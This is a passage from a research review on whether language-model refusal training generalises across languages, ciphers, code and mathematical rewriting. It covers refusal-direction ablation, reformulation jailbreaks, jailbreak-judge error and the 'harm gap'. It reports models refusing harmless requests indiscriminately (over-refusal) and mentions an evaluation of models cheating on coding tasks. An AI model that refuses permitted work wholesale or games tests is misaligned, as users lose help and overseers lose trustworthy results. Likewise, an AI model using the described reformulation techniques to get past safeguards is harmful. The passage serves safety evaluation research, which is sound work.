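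The researchers then estimated the refusal direction in each language by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They removed this direction from an activation x by computing x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is a vector of length one along the direction. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Removing the English direction made every model they tested comply with harmful prompts much more often in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also raised compliance, to close to or above 90% in almost all cases. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma 2's compliance from 57% to 87%.

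These models use much the same internal direction to refuse requests in different languages, including English, German and Thai, as we would expect if safety training carries over. But this shared direction gives little protection when harmful requests don't activate it. Wang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often less distinct outside English, and they think this is why translated jailbreaks still work. They also studied finished models whose safety data they did not control, so some of the shared behavior may come from safety training in several languages.

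In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but tested only one model. That model, Qwen2.5-14B, complied with harmful requests 5% of the time in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction worked almost as well as the English one, but removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, and removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%.

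Since compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A Δ of 1 means the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means no change. Removing the Tajik direction did not change refusal in Tajik (Δ = 0.00), and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more in Bashkir (Δ = −1.30). Ivanova concludes that directions from badly protected languages do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a Δ of about 0.63.

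Most of this has a fairly mundane explanation. If a model hardly ever refuses in Tajik, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless Tajik prompts won't have much to do with refusing. A more informative test added the English refusal direction while the model was reading Tajik, and compliance fell from 92% to 43%. In Bashkir, it fell from 88% to 41%. The model could often be made to refuse in these languages, but it seldom refused in response to the requests alone.

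Both studies count any answer except a refusal as compliance, even a confused one, so the high figures for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik may overstate the harm. Ivanova also reports attack success for Belarusian, where the model complied with 24% of requests but the attack success rate was 16%.

### Whether code is like another language

The German and Russian results are reassuring about code and mathematics only if these resemble German more than Tajik. In one respect they clearly do, because current models read and write code extremely well. If refusal fails in Tajik mainly because models understand Tajik poorly, they should still refuse harmful requests written in Python.

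The languages that models understand best are probably also the ones that appear most often in their safety data, so the cross-language results can't separate these two explanations. Code might separate them, because a model can be excellent at code and still have seen few harmful requests written as code. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small project by Al Sahili from a five-week course, suggests that the safety data matter. Translating the reasoning in the training examples gave better results than training on English alone, often even on English tests.

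The analogy has other problems. People ask for the same things in Korean as in English, so pretraining gives a model plenty of material for matching the two languages. People rarely make everyday requests in set theory. Wang and colleagues also note that programming languages have error messages but, unlike human languages, no customary way to refuse. This could matter when a user demands an answer in code, because a refusal would break the format. Developers had claimed that safety training generalized across languages, but the success of base64 attacks made Wei and colleagues cautious about how far beyond the training data that generalization would extend.

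Translation is a fairly good analogy for surface rewriting but a poor one for deep rewriting, because a French version of the picnic request would still mention the picnic, while the version about agents and priced items does not.

Turning a request into a coding exercise may be closer to changing the task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two tasks for Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images. In visual question answering, the model replies in words, and in visual grounding, it marks where something is in a picture. Safety training on question answering alone barely changed how often the model refused harmful grounding requests. Safety training on grounding alone increased refusal in both tasks, though over-refusal reached 55% on one test of harmless picture questions.

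The difference may come from the harmless examples. Both versions kept the ordinary grounding data, which teach the model to carry out grounding requests. The model that learned to refuse only in question answering therefore saw many grounding requests it should fulfil and none it should refuse. The other model had no safety examples in question answering, harmless or harmful, and its refusals carried over there readily. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found much the same with text. If this explanation is right, the large amount of harmless code in training makes it particularly hard for refusals to carry over to code.

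### Training on traits

Developers can also try to train a general disposition, hoping it will show up everywhere. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model invent realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

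The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that others had built independently. The model with trait training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three.

A further experiment limited the new conversations to health and tested the model on 19 evaluations covering other subjects. The model improved on 17 of them, including one that gives models programming tasks with no honest solution and scores how well they avoid cheating. The model's score on that evaluation rose from 13.6% to 40%, so the conversations about health also changed what it did when writing code.

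The researchers also trained a model on the full set of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the reward seems to have mattered more than the subject matter. Extra refusals explain only part of the trait-trained model's gain. It refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%) and in everyday chat (2.7% against 1.5%). But it gave better answers on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

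This is strong evidence that good behavior can generalize across subjects and tasks, but weaker evidence about harmful requests rewritten as code or mathematics. A model that avoids cheating on programming tasks and is trained to refuse harmful requests can still fail to recognize a harmful request within a programming task.

Not every attempt at broad training works. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, at a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. The documents affected behavior in tests that resembled them, but the effect disappeared in less similar tests. When the model acted as an agent, both kinds of training gave results indistinguishable from no extra training. Rewarding behavior may generalize better than describing it, though the two experiments differ in too many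 ways to be sure.

### What developers report

The most detailed comparison of how models handle the same request in different forms comes from a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) put 60 prohibited questions to its own models and to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with about 20 variations of each question, such as translations and added instructions. The reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) were generally robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly less robust.

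The remaining failures of o3 were mostly limited to base64-style requests, a few translations into languages with little training data, and combinations of techniques. The Claude models largely withstood changes of style, translations and requests in JSON, a data format common in programming, though simple ways of disguising the text occasionally worked. Of the attacks tested, the most effective against the Claude models was a rewording in ordinary English rather than an unusual form.

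OpenAI found that some of Claude's apparent robustness in rarer languages came from not understanding them. After reading many of the supposed failures by hand, it also concluded that errors by the automatic grader accounted for most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's. Reasoning didn't always help. In a separate test, where the model had to tutor mathematics without giving away answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with it.

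Developers report better overall results for newer models but give less detail about how those results vary with the form of the request. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. In its safety overview, OpenAI states that Astra is also more robust to jailbreaks over longer stretches of work. The 91.5% figure covers only cybersecurity and doesn't separate prose from code, so a model could reach it while doing much better on one than the other.

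In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models did. Such requests can be in plain English, so the result doesn't measure refusal of requests written as code. Anthropic also says Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 across its main safety evaluations, but that summary doesn't separate requests in prose from those written as code or mathematics.

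The evidence is a little better for languages. According to *Section 8* of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, 97.84% of the model's responses to single harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences across seven languages. A similar comparison of prose, code and mathematical notation would be more useful for this question than any of the overall figures.

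### Practice or generalization

Developers may have trained their models on these very forms, which weakens all the commercial results as evidence that safety training carries over. Base64 has been a well-known problem since 2023, and the code technique that Ren and colleagues published in 2024 was available to every safety team. Its low success rate on newer models may therefore reflect a patch for that technique rather than a general understanding of harm. Either would protect against the technique itself, but a patch might not protect against a new one.

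A related weakness is that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed against models without this kind of training, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his discussion of o1, *On Deliberative Alignment*. Attackers who study how a model reasons about policy may find approaches that those tests don't include.

Building tests after training helps with the first problem. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication, identifies which alignment evaluations the company built after training. In the same revision, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. But a new test can still use an old format, so its date alone doesn't guarantee that the model never trained on anything similar.

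o3's trouble with base64 counts somewhat against the objection. Wei and colleagues had told OpenAI about this weakness two years earlier, and if o3's successes elsewhere came only from practice on known forms, one would expect base64 to be among the first that OpenAI covered. It may have covered base64 and done it badly, of course.

A form that nobody has used before, such as the encoding that Li, Sovrano and colleagues invented, avoids most of these difficulties. GPT-5.3 Instant almost never complied with harmful requests written in that encoding. Earlier training on the encoding could not have contributed to this result, though OpenAI's other safeguards may have. Gemini 3 Flash complied far more often.

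## The case that attack success rates cannot settle the question

Much of the evidence on both sides consists of attack success rates. Those who think safety training fails outside prose cite high rates, such as the 73.6% for mathematics in 2024, and those who think it carries over cite low rates for newer models. A third group of researchers argues that both are misleading, because a high rate may include many answers that wouldn't help anyone do harm, and a low rate may come from a model that refuses every request in an unfamiliar form, including harmless ones.

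### What counts as a success

Early jailbreak studies often counted an answer as a success if it did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that this measure can be misleading. They tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic had worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In an empty jailbreak, the model doesn't refuse but provides nothing useful. For example, a model asked how to bake bread might say it would be delighted to help and then repeat the question.

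Their own judge, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and "refused" is either 0 or 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no content.

To compare automatic judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to disguised requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with those ratings, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, and asking a language model whether the answer was a refusal overstated it by 0.35. A classifier trained for HarmBench was off by 0.01, about as little as StrongREJECT, so automatic judging can still be useful.

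Judging whether an attack succeeded gets much harder once the obvious refusals are gone. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers without refusal phrases from GPT-4o mini to requests disguised in eight ways, some of them using code. They labelled an answer a success only if the model had understood the original intent and answered it completely. Of the 330 answers, 73 (22%) passed. They then ran existing judges on the same answers, including the one Ren and colleagues had used in their 2024 test with code. The middle column below follows from the error rates Huang and colleagues report.

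| Judge | Answers it counts as successes | Share of those that the human labels confirm |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 24% |
| Ren and colleagues' judge | 35% | 46% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 35% | 53% |
| HarmBench, prompted language model | 34% | 53% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 69% |

Depending on the judge, then, a paper could have reported a success rate of 8% or 92% for the same set of answers.

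Ren and colleagues had found that their judge agreed with people at least 95% of the time. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Huang and colleagues removed the easy cases, ran the judge on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4, and counted a partly helpful answer as a failed attack. That last choice is debatable, since a partial answer may still be dangerous.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model behind it. StrongREJECT missed about three-quarters of the real successes in the earlier test, but when Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran it on the same 330 answers with a newer model, it was 93% accurate. Mu also found that judges that split the decision into parts did better than judges asked for a single verdict.

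*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an even bigger problem. People checked 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the other way round, but its report that the lowest harm scores were the most common fits the counts.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on these answers. However, the sample included only answers that one judge had already flagged, which made them hard cases, and none of the attacks used code or mathematics.

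The same paper explains why repeated attempts make judge errors a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attack can therefore look strong just because it was tried many times.

Judges can also miss real successes. On a set of 600 answers labelled by people, the judge used for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority of three human experts 98.3% of the time on random samples that included attacks using code. But such samples probably contain many clear refusals, which would raise agreement.

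How much these errors matter depends on the true rate. Suppose models really give harmful answers to a share s of requests, and a judge catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The measured rate is then

m = r·s + f·(1 − s)

Given the leaderboard judge's error rates, a true attack success rate of 50% would be reported as 39%, and a true rate of 1% as 3%. The first figure is too low but roughly right. The second is three times the true rate, and most of it is error. The reported rates of 4% and 6% for newer models on the code technique are low enough that a judge's mistakes could account for nearly all of them, so small differences between such models mean very little.

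### Answers that lose quality

An answer can also address the request and be wrong. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that other developers had trained to stop refusing. Dolphin already answered harmful requests, so any change in its answers had to come from the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks that reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless exam questions.

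Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided judges altogether by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, got past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

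Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on answers that got past the refusal. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, so a model that drops from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. The measured taxes ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation to how often the jailbreak worked. A success rate is therefore a poor guide to how good the answers are.

This objection applies less to stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, on Anthropic's Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Losses were larger on questions that needed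 more reasoning, and Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% in an early test on a longer agentic task. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, found that the tax stayed about the same as Llama models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The kind of disguise may explain the difference. Zhu's team used fixed templates and ciphers, from which a capable model can recover the exact question. In Nikolić's study, the largest taxes came from methods in which a second language model rewords the request, which can change what is being asked. When Huang and colleagues rescored older attacks, success rates fell sharply for some methods that restate the request or break it up, because the new version no longer matched the original.

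Deep rewriting into mathematics also relies on a second model to restate the request. If that model leaves out a detail, as the abstract version of the picnic left out Saturday, a more capable target can't recover it. The jailbreak tax may therefore remain substantial for deep rewriting even as it shrinks for ciphers. This is a guess, because neither study of the tax tested requests rewritten as mathematics.

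### The judge in the May 2026 mathematics study

Zhang and colleagues' May 2026 study of mathematical encoding is the largest source of data on deep rewriting. It reports average attack success rates of 46% and 56% on its two collections of requests, compared with 10% and 7% for the same requests in plain text. By September, its three authors were part of a team of ten and had reason to distrust numbers of this kind.

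In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues gave a two-label judge the answers that four models had written to harmless requests in plain text. There was no attack, so the correct number of jailbreaks was zero, but the judge labelled 61% to 70% of the answers as jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the attack success rate it reported equalled one minus the refusal rate to within 0.01, so it was counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude in the supplement that no attack success number in the paper, "and none we previously measured, is reportable."

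Read literally, that sentence covers the May study but doesn't name it. The September paper also cites the May study without retracting it. The judges were similar, but the May judge ran on GPT-5-Nano with HarmBench's instructions, while the September judges ran on GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues did not check the May judge against people or try it on harmless requests, so its error rate is unknown. The May paper lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and adds that a yes-or-no label doesn't show whether an answer is usable or only a partial success.

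If, at worst, the May judge also detected only non-refusal, the figures would show that models declined about 90% of the harmful requests in plain text and only about half of the deeply rewritten ones. That large drop in refusal would still need explaining, but the claim that the models produced harmful content half the time would have no support.

The withdrawal does not cover the 2024 mathematics study, which was done by a different group, Bethany and colleagues, using HarmBench's trained classifier. The classifier disagreed with people on 13 of 100 sampled answers. Even if it wrongly counted all 13 as successful attacks, the average success rate would fall only from 73.6% to about 61%.

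The two mathematics studies also should not be compared with each other. They used different requests, target models, judges and rewriting models, so the drop from 73.6% to around 50% should not be read as progress in safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of this sort. Comparisons within the May study are more reliable because the requests and the judge stay the same.

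### Refusing everything

Most attack studies also send only harmful requests, a problem that a better judge would not fix. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in some unusual form, it may have recognized the harm, or it may refuse anything written in that form. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, distinguishes the two cases.

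Zhang and colleagues measured it for four open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent each set in plain text and again with look-alike characters.

| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: look-alike | Harmless: plain | Harmless: look-alike | Gap: plain | Gap: look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
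| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In plain text, Llama's gap is 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 and Qwen's is almost the same. In look-alike characters, Llama's is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, while Qwen's is 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama slightly ahead of Qwen, although Qwen, unlike Llama, still responds to the content. Such a test would also suggest that Mistral had improved greatly, from 38% refusal to 91%, when it had mostly become less willing to help with anything.

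On harmful requests, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among the four models is 0.57 in plain text but only 0.08 in look-alike characters. Four identical models would typically show a gap of about 0.04 by chance, so 0.08 is barely more than noise. On harmless requests, the gap grows from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 in look-alike characters. Attack studies leave out harmless requests, so they miss nearly all the information about how these models differ on look-alike characters.

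With 100 requests in each cell, each gap is a rough estimate. Mistral's gap could have fallen by chance, but the other three models' gaps fell too far for chance to explain. Misreading doesn't explain those falls either, since the models could decode harmful text and harmless look-alike text about equally well. However, the altered requests came with a sentence announcing the encoding, and that sentence alone accounts for most of the fall in Llama's gap.

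Measuring the harm gap also requires a judge, and this one was told to count an answer as a refusal if it merely repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When two other language models labelled a sample of 200 answers, they classed an estimated 63% and 49% of the supposed refusals as repetition or irrelevance. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changes the results for look-alike characters, but those results still include the irrelevant answers. It is safer to read Llama's 99% as the share of harmless requests that it failed to engage with, for whatever reason.

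A test with only harmful requests can sometimes be more informative than this. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the mathematical bold alphabet, which three of the models could read. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests, Qwen 86% and Tülu 44%, so the harmful requests alone distinguished the models quite well. Llama also recovered a small gap of 0.18. The collapse to zero therefore occurred in only one model with one encoding, and the near-identical scores on harmful requests occurred with only one encoding.

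### What the attack papers left out

Zhang and colleagues surveyed eleven papers on attacks that change the form of a request, to see whether any had put harmless requests through the same change and reported how often models refused them. None of the studies of code, formal logic or mathematics had done so, including the mathematics study, which was Zhang and colleagues' own from May. Bethany and colleagues, whose work the survey doesn't cover, also describe sending only harmful requests.

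One paper on ciphers, by Handa and colleagues, did run the comparison. They rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary, and as many as 40% of the rewritten requests drew responses that treated them as unsafe. Wei and colleagues came close to this comparison in 2023 with a single harmless control prompt. They used it to check whether the model could still answer correctly, and noticed that one model sometimes refused it.

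The survey covered one collection of papers and may have missed numbers that appeared only in charts. It also used a strict standard. For example, Li, Sovrano and colleagues, who taught Llama-3-8B an invented encoding, did not report refusals of harmless requests. But their model answered encoded exam questions about as well as plain ones, so it can't have been refusing many of them. The model was therefore working normally in the encoding when it gave harmful answers at a 40% rate.

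The missing comparison is also a much smaller problem for high success rates than for low ones. A model cannot both refuse a request and comply with it, so a true success rate of 61% means a refusal rate of at most 39%. The harm gap can then be at most 0.39, however the model treats harmless requests, whereas three of the four models in the table had plain-text gaps of about 0.8. If the judge in the 2024 mathematics study was even roughly right, those models had lost much of their protection, whatever a harmless control would have shown.

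Testing harmless requests in the same form is essential when attack success rates are low. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of harmful requests in the invented encoding, and GPT-5 chat complied with 6% of those in the code technique. These are good results if the models still helped with harmless requests in the same form. If they didn't, the models were avoiding the form itself, and the low rates are little evidence that safety training carried over. With a sound judge, an attack success rate can show that safety training failed for some form of request, but not that it transferred.

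### How far the critique reaches

The four models in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about larger ones. A stronger model might process look-alike characters with little difficulty and keep its full harm gap, so the collapse in Llama-3.1-8B may not occur in a leading commercial model.

A more serious limitation is that look-alike characters are neither code nor deep rewriting. Honest users rarely write in Cyrillic look-alikes, so a developer might reasonably accept refusals of such text. But programmers send harmless code all day, and a coding assistant that refused most of it would be useless, so developers have strong reasons to keep those refusals rare. The same goes for set theory homework. Models therefore probably refuse very little harmless code or mathematics. If so, the harm gap would be close to the refusal rate on harmful requests,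 and the usual test would miss less. This is still a guess, because the comparison has not been run.

Finally, some answers are harmful by any standard. Under the strict labels of Huang and colleagues, 73 of the 330 answers were complete responses to the original harmful question. Souly and colleagues, who set out to expose exaggerated claims, still found one attack that averaged above 0.7 out of 1 on all three safety-trained models they tested, though it worked by rewording requests in ordinary prose. In mathematics, the published excerpts from the May study include a one-sided essay on the causes of a war, and a reader can see without a judge that this is what the original request asked for. It is unclear how many of the answers counted as successes were like that essay and how many only solved a mathematical problem.

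## Which part of a reformulation weakens refusal

Rewriting a request as mathematics adds notation, usually adds instructions about what to do with the problem, and may remove the words that made the original recognizable. Any of these changes could lower refusals, and developers would need a different remedy for each. If notation is the cause, they need safety examples in that notation. If the instructions are the cause, similar instructions should also weaken refusal of requests in plain English. If the loss of the original wording is the cause, an indirect request in ordinary prose should work about as well as one in set theory.

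### Six rewritings of the same requests

The May 2026 mathematics study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of notation from that of wording. All six of its rewritings use mathematical notation. Three are surface rewritings that keep the text. The other three are deep rewritings, which GPT-4.1-Mini wrote in set theory, formal logic and quantum mechanics. The eight target models were GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B.

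On the 159 requests from HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 46.3% for deep rewriting, 11.0% for surface rewriting and 10.0% for plain requests. All eight models received the deep rewritings and the plain requests, but only four received the surface rewritings. The four left out include GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini, on which deep rewriting succeeded least often, so the published averages understate the difference between deep and surface rewriting. The table shows HarmBench results for the four models that received both kinds of rewriting, averaged over the three rewritings of each kind.

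| Model | Plain | Surface rewriting | Deep rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 12.6% | 22.9% | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 1.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 10.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Average | 8.0% | 11.0% | 56.2% |

When both are tested on the same models, deep rewriting beats surface rewriting by 45 percentage points instead of 35. Results are similar for the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with averages of 64.2% for deep rewriting, 8.8% for surface rewriting and 5.8% for plain requests.

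Zhang and colleagues conclude that surface rewriting works no better than sending the plain request, which is roughly true on average but not for individual models. Surface rewriting about doubled the success rate on three models and cut it sharply on Claude, and the changes went in the same directions on JailbreakBench. Some of these differences are small enough for judge error to matter, but the odd formatting seems to have made Claude more cautious without having that effect on the others.

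Two of the surface rewritings treat the request's text the same way and differ only in the formula around it. Attacks using the simpler formula succeeded 15.4% of the time on HarmBench, and those using the more elaborate one succeeded 7.4% of the time. So more notation does not seem to help an attacker, and notation alone is a poor explanation for the high success rates under deep rewriting.

### What else changed

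Zhang and colleagues caution that deep and surface rewritings also differ in length, structural complexity and formatting, so the gap cannot be attributed to depth alone without further experiments.

Length is an unlikely cause, judging by one of their experiments. They sent each prompt written out twice, in 56 combinations of model, collection and form of request. The success rate changed by an average of −0.46 percentage points, and by no more than five points in 48 of the 56 cases. Complexity remains a possible cause, because repeating a prompt makes it longer but not more complex.

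The caveat omits a difference that may matter more. The deep rewritings all came with one set of instructions to the target model, and the surface rewritings with another. Zhang and colleagues call the instructions for the deep versions critical to getting a harmful answer, yet they do not report sending plain requests with them. Some of the 45 points may therefore be due to the instructions rather than the mathematics. The 2024 study by Bethany and colleagues has the same weakness.

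It is also unclear how much of the original wording deep rewriting removes. In the excerpts that Zhang and colleagues publish, the symbols have English definitions, and a reader can easily tell which war the problem is about. But the request for a persuasive article has become a request for a proof. In the experiment on research misconduct, replacing a request for help with a request for a judgment also had a large effect on refusals, but there it increased them.

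Of the three deep rewritings, set theory and formal logic each succeeded about 50% of the time on HarmBench across the eight models, and quantum mechanics succeeded 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the quantum versions did worse because their labels gave away the meaning. If they are right, models refuse more often when revealing words remain, which would support the view that losing the original wording weakens refusal. But the set theory and logic excerpts have revealing labels too. Quantum mechanics is also harder, and some models may have failed to understand it.

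### Instructions around the request

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* includes the control that the mathematics study lacks. This template control keeps the sentence that announces the encoding but leaves the request in plain text. Zhang and colleagues tried it on their four open models and compared the harm gap with the gaps for plain requests and for requests in look-alike characters. They ran this separately from their main experiment, so the figures differ slightly from the harm gaps given earlier.

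| Model | Gap: plain | Gap: sentence only | Gap: sentence and look-alike characters | Loss from sentence | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

On Llama, the sentence alone accounted for 0.67 of the total loss of 0.84, even though the request that followed was in ordinary English. On Qwen, the characters caused the loss, and the sentence made almost no difference. Tülu was more like Llama, and its loss from the characters was too small to distinguish from chance. On Mistral, the two effects went in opposite directions, and the total loss could be due to chance.

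Llama's loss again came from refusing harmless requests, not from answering harmful ones. The sentence alone raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, so the rewriting made this model's refusals indiscriminate without weakening them. The control is also slightly artificial because the sentence describes an encoding that isn't there, and Llama may have reacted to the mismatch.

Refusal of harmful requests did fall in the mathematical bold alphabet, to 44% on Tülu, which refused only 6% of the harmless requests in bold. This is a real loss of protection on the encoding that looks most like mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report the template control only for look-alike characters, so either the bold letters or the sentence that introduced them could have caused the drop.

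A different instruction can instead make the same Llama model refuse less. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes tests of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. When the researchers added an instruction about the format of the answer, their measure of refusal collapsed. The effect was about the same whether the instruction came from the user or from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A sentence that only presented the item as multiple choice did not have this effect.

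Competing objectives explain this result well, because a model cannot refuse and also follow an instruction that allows only one kind of answer. A coding task or a proof may create the same conflict, and Ren and colleagues gave roughly this explanation for the success of their coding tasks.

Without using any code or mathematics, one sentence made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly everything, and another sharply reduced its measured refusal rate. Both mathematics studies changed the instructions and the form of the request together, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from the form.

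### When a model cannot follow the new form

An attack also fails if the model doesn't understand it. Vicuna-13B had no explicit safety training, yet in the May study it gave fewer harmful answers to each of the three deep rewritings than any of the four models in the first table. On HarmBench it complied with 21.4% of the quantum mechanics versions, while those four models complied with 45% to 51% of them. Its rate for plain requests was about the same, 22.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute Vicuna's low rates on the rewritings to weak mathematical reasoning, which seems right. GPT-5 complied with even fewer of the quantum mechanics versions, 13.2%, but it is much better at mathematics than GPT-4o-Mini, so its safety training or the filter on OpenAI's service is a more likely cause.

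Comprehension is difficult to measure from answers alone, because a refusal doesn't show how much of the request the model understood. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested comprehension separately in ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The study used 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and three changes of script: Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in Latin letters, and English with digits replacing some letters.

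After rewriting, the average refusal rate fell from 93% to 25% for Arabic, from 93% to 32% for Hindi and from 98% to 48% for English. Off-topic answers replaced most of the refusals, making up 64% of all answers for rewritten Arabic, 58% for rewritten Hindi and 52% for rewritten English. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 1.0% of all 12,000 answers, and in no more than 4.5% for any one model and rewriting. A paper that counted every answer except a refusal as a success would have reported attack success rates of 52% to 75%.

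To test comprehension, Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request with four possible meanings and measured the probability it gave to each answer letter. The model wrote nothing, so it could not refuse. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, where guessing would give 25%. It was still right 56.5% of the time when the four options were in English, so that it couldn't match sounds between the two scripts. Yet it refused only 5% of the requests in Latin letters, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

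So the models could often work out what a request meant when asked, but did not do so when answering it. When Bin Safi had models decode the request and then respond to their own decoding, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Whether a model understands a request therefore depends partly on its default behavior as well as its ability.

These models were fairly small, and the rewritings changed only characters. The main measurements also cut off each answer after 96 tokens, although harmful content stayed at or below 4.0% in a check with 256. If a weak model stops refusing requests in a new form, it may not understand them, which could also explain a low rate of harmful answers. A stronger model could produce more harmful answers because it understands the requests, or fewer because it understands them well enough to refuse.

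### Newer models

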